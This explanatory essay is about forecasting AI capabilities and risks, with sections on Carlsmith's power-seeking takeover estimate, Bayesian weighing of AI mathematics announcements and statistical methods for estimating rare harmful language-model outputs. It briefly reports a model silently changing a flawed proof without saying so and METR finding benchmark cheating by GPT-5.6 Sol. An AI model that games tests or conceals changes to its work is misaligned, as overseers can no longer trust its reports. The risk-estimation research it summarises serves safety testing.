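Asteroid impacts are the best case for extending a trend from small events to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can infer from them how often large ones occur. Physics gives a reason to expect this relation between size and frequency to hold, and data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. Even then, titotal adds, nobody can reliably estimate whether people would manage to deflect an incoming asteroid.

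For AI capabilities, forecasters have plenty of recent data but no comparable theory. Short extrapolations are still reasonable. Going from 16 hours to 500 is a factor of about 32, far less than the ten-million-fold extrapolation in the terrorism example. But individual models can fall far from the trend, as Astra did when it scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. A forecaster should therefore state how widely models have scattered around the trend as well as the value the trend predicts.

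Other methods can also contain hidden assumptions about trends. To extend his estimates to later years, Davidson assumed that the number of AI researchers would grow by 11% a year until 2036, and that spending on computation would reach $1 billion by then and stay constant. A reader who wants to update the forecast could start with those assumptions.

### Multiplying the steps

When a claim is too complicated to judge whole, a forecaster can list the steps that would all have to happen for it to come true. The chance that they all happen is the chance of the first, multiplied by the chance of the second given the first, and so on. Six steps at 70% each give 12%, while six at 50% give 1.6%. Many people would find it hard to say whether a step deserves 50% or 70%, but making that choice for all six steps changes the result more than sevenfold.

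Nate Silver, the American election forecaster, used this method in 2015 to estimate Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. He described six stages that Trump had to survive, gave him a 50% chance at each and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later acknowledged that his figure had been far too low. titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was overlooking the correlation between stages.

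To see how much correlation can matter, suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. Before the race, his chance of surviving any given stage is 50%, and multiplying that figure across six stages gives 1.6%. But a candidate who survives the first stage is probably strong, so his chance at the second rises to 82%, then approaches 90% at later stages. His true chance of surviving all six is about 27%.

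The philosopher Carlsmith made the best-known calculation of this kind about AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the chance that by 2070 humanity permanently loses power to AI systems with faulty objectives. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build and afford AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring it | 65% |
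| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that seek unintended power but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause very large damage, such as over $1 trillion | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

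The product is about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith said that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Small changes to several steps can produce a revision that large. Raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15%, so that 40% becomes 46%, doubles the total. When he tested low and high inputs, the totals ranged from about 1% to 40%. He also reported that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

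Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, and others warn of a "multiple stage fallacy". Multiplying the probabilities of a claim's steps is valid, but people often get those probabilities wrong. Many are reluctant to give any step more than about 90%, so any claim split into enough steps will look improbable. When judging a later step, they may also fail to imagine how different the world would look if the earlier steps had happened. Some steps are also optional, because the outcome could happen another way.

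Carlsmith took some precautions against these errors. He stated each step as conditional on the previous ones, and he repeated the exercise with only three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He found this cross-check somewhat helpful but noted that he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six steps. His total covers only catastrophes caused by power-seeking systems, not all existential risk from AI.

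The same technique can exaggerate a danger just as easily. Somebody could list six things that must all go right for humanity to keep control of AI, give each a 70% chance, and conclude that the chance of failure is 88%. Before accepting either result, a reader should ask whether every listed step is necessary.

Listing the different ways an event could happen tends to raise its estimated probability, whereas splitting it into required steps tends to lower it. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) found that people judge an event more probable when its description lists particular cases, and less probable when the alternatives to it are broken down in the same way. For example, people tend to rate death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" as more probable than death from "natural causes", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. A forecaster who lists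 five ways a laboratory might achieve a breakthrough may therefore raise her estimate without having learned anything. It is worth estimating the probability of the claim as a whole, then by required steps, and then by possible routes. If the three answers are far apart, she should report a wide range.

### When the steps themselves are uncertain

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the health economist Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step in an argument based on Carlsmith's, assuming that AGI is invented. Multiplying the average answers for each step gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from an out-of-control system. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which drew one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied those answers together. About half the results were below 3%, while about 5% were at 50% or higher. Their geometric mean,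 an average based on multiplying rather than adding, was 1.6%.

The low results are common because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Multiplying four steps at 60% and one at 10% gives about 1.3%, and adding a step that is certain leaves the product at 1.3%.

The 1.6% that Bates presents as the best estimate of the risk is the wrong figure for a bet or a calculation of expected loss. Suppose somebody thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 35%. The geometric mean is about 6%, but a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if the catastrophe happens is 18 cents, the ordinary average. Because Bates drew each step independently, the ordinary average of the simulations should be close to the original 18.7%, so the simulation gives no reason to cut the probability from 18.7% to 1.6%.

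The simulation is useful because it shows the wide range of results behind that single probability. The median was just under 3%, but a minority of very dangerous cases pulled the average several times higher. Bates reasonably argues that it is worth finding out which kind of case is real. But the spread mostly reflects disagreement between respondents, and the simulation combines one respondent's estimate for one step with another's for the next. If respondents who were worried about one step tended to worry about the others too, the simulation would miss that correlation.

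### Can anyone estimate a risk with no precedent and no theory?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these methods can estimate the probability of extinction from AI reliably enough for public policy. They reject the proposed reference classes, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, arguing that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. There is also no theory like the one for asteroids. Some researchers estimate the computing power that AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but this comparison rests on much weaker assumptions than the asteroid theory and doesn't address loss of control.

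That leaves personal judgement, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers" in "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy". In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least a hundred times lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good record on ordinary questions shows skill at estimating such rare events.

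Narayanan and Kapoor object partly on political grounds. They argue that a government that restricts the release of AI models burdens people who may reasonably disagree with it, so it owes them a justification they can examine. They do not object to forecasts of extinction risk as academic work, and they accept that companies may find them useful.

Defenders of these forecasts reply that many serious risks have no clear reference class. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, for example, but governments still have to prepare for nuclear escalation. They also have to divide money between asteroids, climate change and AI, and the risk with the best data is not necessarily the largest. People who refuse to give a number still act on an estimate, and calling a risk "negligible" is a vaguer claim about its probability than a number would be.

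They add that a series of forecasts can be informative even when each is rough. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021. It had reached 70% by 11 February 2022, when some commentators were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February.

This reply is persuasive about forecasting unusual events in general, but weaker on extinction from AI. The Ukraine forecasters could follow troop movements and learned the outcome within months. Disagreement about AI extinction comes largely from different views of how the world works, which a few months of news may not change. The hundredfold gap between forecasters is a good reason for governments to prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

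Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as performance on benchmarks, because these events are neither unique nor rare and forecasters can build a record on them. Their main concern is ambiguity in how the milestones are defined. For example, the combined forecast of more than 1,300 people on Metaculus was a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the figure, but only because the question defines success as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They consider that definition too weak to matter much for policy.

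### A first estimate for the research project

The developer's claim about a three-month research project is much more like a milestone forecast than an extinction forecast, because the ten-project test would settle it. To find a first number, a forecaster should ask what chance of passing that test she would have given the model the day before the announcement. If she let the announcement influence her starting point and then adjusted for it, she would count the same evidence twice. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

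She might start by counting failed attempts, treating each new leading model as one attempt. Suppose there have been 20 such models and none could pass the test. Based on earlier AI goals of similar difficulty, she estimates that the first model had a 1 in 10 chance of passing. The chance for the next model is then 1/(10 + 20), or 3.3%. If she had given the first model a 1 in 2 chance, the result would be 4.5%, and with 1 in 100 it would be 0.8%. This method probably underrates the newest model, because it treats all the models as equally capable.

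The trend already accounts for improvement. If it puts the newest models at a time horizon of 16 hours, this one has to be five doublings above the trend to pass. If models scatter around the trend in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 doublings, five doublings is two standard deviations, and the chance of being at least that far above the trend is 2.3%. A standard deviation of 2 doublings would give 0.6%, and 3.5 would give 7.7%. The standard deviation has to be large because it includes errors in measuring time horizons and the difference between short test tasks and real research, as well as genuine leaps in capability.

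Her two central answers, 3.3% and 2.3%, average 2.8%, so she might start from about 3%, with a range from about 0.6% to 8%. The agreement between the two answers is only weak evidence for the estimate, because she chose the inputs to both calculations, and a forecaster with slightly different opinions could have defended 1% or 6%.

The range is wide enough to change a decision. The $20 million precaution against a $1 billion loss, described earlier, is worth buying if the probability is 3% or 8%, but not if it is 0.6%. A company facing that choice has good reason to look for more evidence before relying on the first number.

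## How far should an announcement, a demonstration or a failed test move the number?

The forecaster left the developer's announcement out of her 3% estimate. The announcement is evidence, since a company is more likely to say its model can do three months of research if it's true. How far it should raise her estimate depends on how often companies would say the same about models that can't.

### Bayes' rule in odds

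Bayes' rule turns that comparison into arithmetic. In terms of odds, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive the evidence sounds.

Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the developer would make this announcement if its model could do the work, and a 0.1 chance if it could not. (All numbers in the running example are illustrative.) The likelihood ratio is 3. The starting probability of 3% is odds of 3 to 97, and multiplying by 3 gives odds of 9 to 97, a probability of 8.5%.

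Outside testers then get a few days with the model, which is too little time for the full ten-project test that would settle the claim. They run a shortened version, and the model fails. A capable model would fail this version with probability 0.4, because testers often miss a capability, and an incapable one would fail with probability 0.98. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.41, which lowers the estimate to about 3.6%.

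The same calculation is easier to follow as a count of cases. Of 10,000 models like this one, 300 can do the work and 9,700 can't. Developers announce success for 90 of the capable models and 970 of the others. Of those, 36 capable models and about 951 incapable ones fail the short test. The 36 capable models are therefore 3.6% of the models that were announced as successes and then failed the test.

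Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if nothing connects the announcement and the test result except whether the claim is true. They would have another connection if, for example, the developer had picked the test projects.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Original value | Values tried | Estimate after both pieces of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
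| Starting probability | 3% | 0.6% or 8% | 0.7% or 9.6% |
| Chance of the announcement if the claim is true | 0.3 | 0.15 or 0.6 | 1.9% or 7.0% |
| Chance of the announcement if the claim is false | 0.1 | 0.25 or 0.02 | 1.5% or 16% |
| Chance of failing the test if the claim is true | 0.4 | 0.1 or 0.8 | 0.9% or 7.0% |
| Chance of failing the test if the claim is false | 0.98 | 1 or 0.9 | 3.6% or 4.0% |

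Because the rule multiplies its inputs, the input that matters most is the one that could be wrong by the largest factor. Here that is the starting probability, closely followed by the chance of a false announcement. Choosing 0.1 rather than 0.02 for that chance changes the ratio fivefold, which is easy to overlook because both numbers look small.

The last row hardly matters because the model failed. A pass would have raised the estimate from 8.5% to 74%, because capable models pass 60% of the time and incapable ones 2% of the time. If incapable models passed 10% of the time, a pass would have raised it only to 36%. So before relying on good news, a forecaster should ask what else could have produced it if the claim were false.

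### What else could have produced the evidence?

A developer's statement is usually the weakest kind of evidence, because a company that is exaggerating or mistaken would make it too. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who lists Erdős's problems on a website, objected at once. He had marked the problems "open" because he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. The researchers admitted the mistake. The episode was evidence only that GPT-5 is good at searching the literature.

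A statement like this can be wrong even if everyone involved is honest. The solutions already existed, so a mathematician who checked only whether they were correct could have confirmed every one. A model that could find existing solutions but not produce new ones would have given the same list.

Demonstrations are harder to fake than statements, but the developer chooses which ones to show. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which describes itself as a selection. If a model can complete one research project in ten and its developer tries thirty, the developer will have about three successes to show. These prove that the model can succeed, but they are poor evidence that it would complete five projects out of ten.

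*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports a complaint from the mathematician Terence Tao that companies announce their successes in AI mathematics but not their failures, so outsiders don't know the success rate. Companies also often don't disclose the cost, the number of attempts or how much human mathematicians guided the work.

A benchmark score shows how many problems a model attempted as well as how many it solved, if outsiders fix the questions in advance and report every result. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom chose 68 statements of Erdős problems that were unsolved in August 2026 and that he considered important and difficult. The research organisation Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing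 FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and the other four models solved none.

An incapable model would almost never solve even two of the problems. It couldn't have memorised the solutions, because none existed, and it can't pass by proving something easier, because the checker compares the submitted theorem with a trusted copy. Many benchmarks have weaker protection, so a score on one of them could come from leaked answers or the kind of cheating METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol.

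When outsiders replicate a result, the developer no longer controls what people see. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes a comment saying that after OpenAI announced its ten results, other people got GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable to prove one of them, the existence of nonsofic groups, in ordinary chat sessions. This is good evidence that current models can find such a proof, but weaker evidence that they would have found it unprompted, because the people who tried already knew the problem was within a model's reach.

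### Proofs that a computer has checked

A formally checked proof is the strongest evidence in this list, because a false theorem should almost never pass the check. But the proof supports only the theorem, and an announcement usually includes other claims too.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, claims a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and the question is whether a smooth flow can break down. The company said its system had proved that it can, because a fluid that starts at rest, with a smooth force acting on it, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. It released a written proof and a Lean version.

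Mathematicians told NPR (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026) that they believed the proof was technically correct, though they had learned little from its 166 dense pages. In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the written proof doesn't match the Lean code. In one lemma, for instance, the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code needs five and uses a different argument.

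They also gave Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write that argument in Lean, Astra fixed the error without saying so and returned a valid proof. A successful Lean check is therefore weak evidence that the written argument is sound, because the model may have used a different argument in Lean.

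The mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the main result. Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. As of the autumn of 2026, the theorem looks secure, but the written argument still needs ordinary review. Neither check shows how independently the system worked. OpenAI's staff assigned separate groups of agents to different versions of the problem, moved agents to Navier–Stokes after a related problem was solved, and used another AI tool to pass useful ideas between groups.

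Somebody also has to confirm that the theorem at the top of the Lean file correctly states the original problem. When OpenAI claimed in October to have proved part of another Millennium Prize problem, on the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics, it asked five outside physicists to check this. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they said they were satisfied on 10 November, although they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

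### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's largest release of mathematics mixed several of these kinds of evidence. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family answers one problem, the claimed success rate was about 9%. OpenAI did not publish the problems the model failed to solve.

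The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised fourteen others, correcting proofs and claims among other things.

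Mathematicians had checked only some of the 722 papers, so three withdrawals don't establish an error rate of 0.4%. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty papers in his field, number theory, and considered seven relevant. One of those seven had a Lean proof.

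A forecaster should therefore give different probabilities to different statements about this release. The model can almost certainly prove many new theorems, given how many have passed a formal check. A forecaster should be noticeably less confident in a particular result without a Lean proof until a specialist has read it. The release does not show how often the model succeeds on problems that a mathematician would choose.

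### One source, many reports

If ten news stories about an announcement all repeat one press release, they would appear whether or not the claim were true. Once a reader has counted the press release, the stories therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 1. A reader who sees all ten may still feel ten times as sure of the claim. Counting them as independent evidence, each with a ratio of 3, would multiply the odds by 59,049 and raise the 3% to more than 99.9%.

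The first reports on Navier–Stokes depended heavily on OpenAI. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* drew on the company's post and other outlets' coverage of it, so its figures for agents and hours don't independently confirm OpenAI's account. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, added the useful fact that no outsider had yet examined the evidence. Colleagues can also repeat one another's errors, as other OpenAI researchers did when they echoed Weil's mistaken statement in October 2025.

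A second report counts as further evidence if it would have been different had the claim been false. A report meets this test if the reporter had an independent specialist examine the work. Partly dependent reports should count for less than fully independent ones, because two specialists who read the same incomplete data may share a mistake.

Silence from critics can also be evidence if outsiders can check the claim. Suppose critics would expose four out of five false claims of a certain kind within a month. A claim that survives the month then has a likelihood ratio of about 5 in its favour. Bloom could correct Weil quickly because the problems and papers were public. Outsiders couldn't check claims about an unreleased model that way, so a quiet month would barely raise the forecaster's 8.5%.

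The source's reliability should be counted only once. If 5% of a company's past announcements of this kind were true, then 5% is already an estimate for the next one after hearing it, and multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio of 3 would count the announcement twice. People can also mistakenly assume that a source is as reliable on improbable claims as on ordinary ones. A source with a likelihood ratio of 3 is right 75% of the time about claims that start at 50%, but only 8.5% of the time about claims that start at 3%.

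### Doubted, then confirmed

After the GPT-5 episode, it was reasonable to doubt that AI could solve an important Erdős problem. Tao thought at the time that AI's most immediate use in mathematics was to speed up tedious work such as literature searches. Bloom had criticised people for treating Erdős problems as a measure of AI progress, because many of the ones AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques.

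On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He believed the number grows only slightly faster than n, but the model found arrangements with more pairs than that. OpenAI had sent the proof to independent mathematicians, and nine of them signed a companion paper. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post, names Bloom and the Fields medallist Tim Gowers among them. A later effort turned the 18-page proof into 1.2 million lines of Lean, most of which derive an established result that Lean's library lacked.

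Bloom now counts this among three AI solutions to famous problems that together represent "a watershed moment" for AI in mathematics. His change of mind fits the evidence. In October 2025 he had good reason to think that GPT-5 had only found old papers. By May 2026 he and others had examined a new proof of a result that specialists had failed to settle, so that explanation no longer applied.

The confirmation doesn't make Weil's statement true, since it concerned a different model and different problems. But a forecaster who had treated his mistake as evidence that no AI would solve such a problem soon would have been badly wrong. A retraction removes the support that the claim had provided and is a reason to trust the speaker's next claim less, but it is only slight evidence against the capability itself.

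### Do extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence?

The maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, popularized by the astronomer Carl Sagan, is arithmetically correct. An extraordinary claim starts with a low probability, and raising that probability to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio equal to the initial odds against the claim. The required ratio is about 32 for a claim that starts at 3%, 999 for one that starts at 0.1%, and about a million for one that starts at one in a million.

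The AI researcher Mark Xu argues in his 2021 essay *Strong Evidence is Common* that such evidence is common and can be easy to get, though many people assume otherwise. When he tells a stranger his name, the stranger would probably bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence says "Mark Xu". Before he spoke, the odds that this was his name were perhaps one to a million, so his statement had a likelihood ratio of about 20 million.

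Xu's example works because people rarely lie about their names, and a liar could have chosen any of countless other names. AI companies, however, gain from exaggeration, and "our model can do months of research" is just what an exaggerating company would say, so the forecaster gave the announcement a ratio of 3.

Still, evidence about AI can be as strong as Xu describes. On Friday 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that by Saturday, independent mathematicians had run several proof-checkers on it and confirmed that every step was valid. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that James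 Maynard of the University of Oxford put his confidence at 98 or 99%. If he had given an unchecked claim to have proved the hypothesis a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right (an illustrative figure), reaching 98% would have taken a likelihood ratio of about 49,000.

The chance of a mundane mistake limits how strong such evidence can be. Hindustan Times adds that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the formal statement matches the real hypothesis. Suppose one false claim in a hundred would still come with a Lean file that passes every check, because of a misstated theorem or a bug. The ratio then can't exceed 100, which would raise a probability of one in a thousand to only 9%. Maynard must either have thought such a mistake far less likely or have started well above one in a thousand. For a very improbable claim, reading the formal statement carefully can be more informative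 than running the checker again.

### When a failed test means little

A failed test is weak evidence when a capable model would probably have failed it too. Epoch's work on the Erdős problems gives an idea of how often that happens. Astra solved two problems in the official run, and three more when Epoch's researchers ran the same version again with larger budgets and varied setups. The official run therefore missed three of the five problems that Astra is known to be able to solve.

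The $300 limit explains part of this, because each of the three extra solutions cost more than that, and the most expensive cost $1,384. Chance explains some of the rest, since even with the larger budgets Astra solved two of these problems in only one attempt out of three. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a model can solve a problem in a third of its attempts, and a 90% chance that it can't solve the problem at all. One failed attempt should lower her 10% only to 6.9%.

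More failures lower the estimate further, provided they don't share a cause. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a model may find a correct argument but be unable to write it in Lean, often because the argument relies on known results that Lean's library lacks. Ten failures with that cause are little more evidence than one. The software around the model can also be a shared cause, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. A model may also have a capability that nobody has tested. Sol and Fable could apparently prove that nonsofic groups exist before anyone thought to try them on it.

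One model's failure is even weaker evidence about what the next model will do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, including many from OpenAI's release that month. Astra had failed to solve 12 of those 17 in every attempt Epoch made. Those failures are still fair evidence about Astra at the budgets Epoch tried, but anyone who took them as a forecast for AI in general would have been wrong within two months.

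A failure counts heavily when a capable model would almost certainly have passed. Astra solved one of the Erdős problems in all six of its attempts, for $271 or less each time, so a model that repeatedly fails on it under the same conditions is very probably worse than Astra at that problem. The testers of the three-month research claim could try to make a failure similarly informative by asking for more time and using the developer's own software. If that cut the chance of missing the capability from 0.4 to 0.1, a failure would lower the estimate to 0.9%. The $20 million precaution would then no longer be worth buying, because it justifies its price only when the estimate is above 2%.

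## How low can a justified estimate go?

One thorough failed test would bring the forecaster's estimate for the three-month research claim below 1%. More failed tests could lower it further, and so could an argument that the model can't do the work. But a model that fails every test may still succeed on rare occasions, and the argument may contain a mistake. The lowest estimate she can defend depends on both possibilities.

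### What a clean record leaves open

Suppose a model fails a task in each of n independent attempts. If its true success rate is p, the chance of that record is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers reject any rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't reject therefore satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

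After 100 failed attempts, the success rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, a hundred further attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Laplace's rule gives a lower estimate, about a 1% chance of success on the next attempt. Even by that rule, a user who reads "0 out of 100" as "never" has a 50% chance of being wrong within the next hundred attempts.

The 95% describes how the rule performs over many tests, not the probability that this model's rate is below 3%. A tester with other reasons to expect a low rate can believe it is well below 3%, but the hundred attempts alone don't justify that belief.

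The number of failures needed to reject a claim that a model can do something depends on what "can" means. If it means succeeding at least half the time, a model that met that standard would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing ten independent attempts in a row. If it means succeeding once in a million attempts, a tester needs three million failures to reject the claim. At $300 an attempt, the limit Epoch AI set for the Erdős problems, that would cost $900 million.

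### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers met this limit decades ago in software for critical tasks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the reliability requirements for such software are often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. They added that developers don't usually demonstrate rigorously that software in the most critical roles meets its requirements.

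Testing alone could rarely justify a very low estimate. Suppose a requirement allows one failure in a billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on ten thousand. Any significant change to the software would also cast doubt on whether the earlier results still applied.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but another part of the standard acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect that expert judgement will still be needed where testing falls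 short, because much of the uncertainty comes from what people don't know about a system. They want engineers to treat their confidence in reliability claims formally.

### Learning more from each query

A tester can estimate how likely a language model is to give a bad answer to a particular query. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and usually chooses among them at random, so the same query can produce many different answers. The tester can sample thousands of these answers or directly calculate the probability of a specific one.

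Repeated sampling can greatly change the result of a safety test. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had produced at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

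An automatic judge marked these answers, and even rare errors matter at this scale. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would mark about 63% of requests as having produced a harmful answer, even if none had. Olmo's much lower figure under the same judge suggests that such errors don't explain most of Llama's result.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the probability that each tested query produces a bad answer to predict failures among many more queries. Much of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. The researchers found that the highest probability, Q, tends to rise with the number of queries, n, and that once n is large enough, a graph of −ln(−ln Q) against ln n is close to a straight line. They fitted the line to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and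 extended it to larger n.

Suppose the highest probability of a bad output from any single query is one in a million (10⁻⁶) among 100 queries and one in ten thousand (10⁻⁴) among 1,000 (illustrative figures). The exponent has moved a third of the way to zero. If it does the same with every further tenfold increase in queries, the highest probability will be about 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries, sampled once each, would probably have found no bad outputs.

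To check the method, the team generated queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test queries. This advantage matters because a forecast that is too low gives a developer false reassurance.

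A tiny chance of a bad answer on each query can also add up to a large risk over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries independently has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is about 63%.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect the straight line. But the forecasts depend heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest, and the experiments never extended the line by more than a factor of a thousand. Jones and colleagues think the method could reach billions of queries, but nobody can check this before a model's release. They assumed that users would send the same kinds of query as the testers, whereas attackers change their queries when the first ones fail.

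### Making a rare event common

Importance sampling estimates the probability of an event without waiting for it to happen at its natural rate. The tester alters the model to make the event common, then gives each occurrence less weight to correct for the change. If the original model produces output y with probability p(y) and the altered one with probability q(y), each occurrence counts as p(y)/q(y).

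Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, so 500 samples would most likely contain none. If an altered version makes every such answer 1,000 times as likely, 500 samples from it will contain about 50 harmful answers. Counting each as one thousandth of an answer and dividing the total by 500 gives the original rate of one in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues made their altered models by shifting the target model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) towards harmful responses. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

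The method can underestimate a probability without any warning. If an event can happen in two ways and the altered model produces only one of them, the sample will usually contain no sign of the other.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods on much rarer events. Wu and Hilton fed random strings of tokens to three small language models and asked how often each model would predict a particular next token. They found the true rates by running the models on about 4.3 billion inputs for each of eight kinds of text. They then selected tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000 and limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few to see most of these events even once.

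Besides importance sampling, they tried a method that doesn't need to find an example of the event. They recorded the model's activations on ordinary inputs, split each recording into two parts, and recombined parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This gives n² combinations from n recordings, and some may produce the rare token even if no recording did. Importance sampling was the more accurate of the two methods, but both were more accurate than simple sampling.

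Wu and Hilton still see promise in the second approach, because for some events it is much easier to estimate the probability than to find an example. A cryptographic hash function, for example, turns any input into a scrambled number. Searching for an input that gives a chosen number is infeasible, but treating the outputs as random makes that number's probability easy to estimate.

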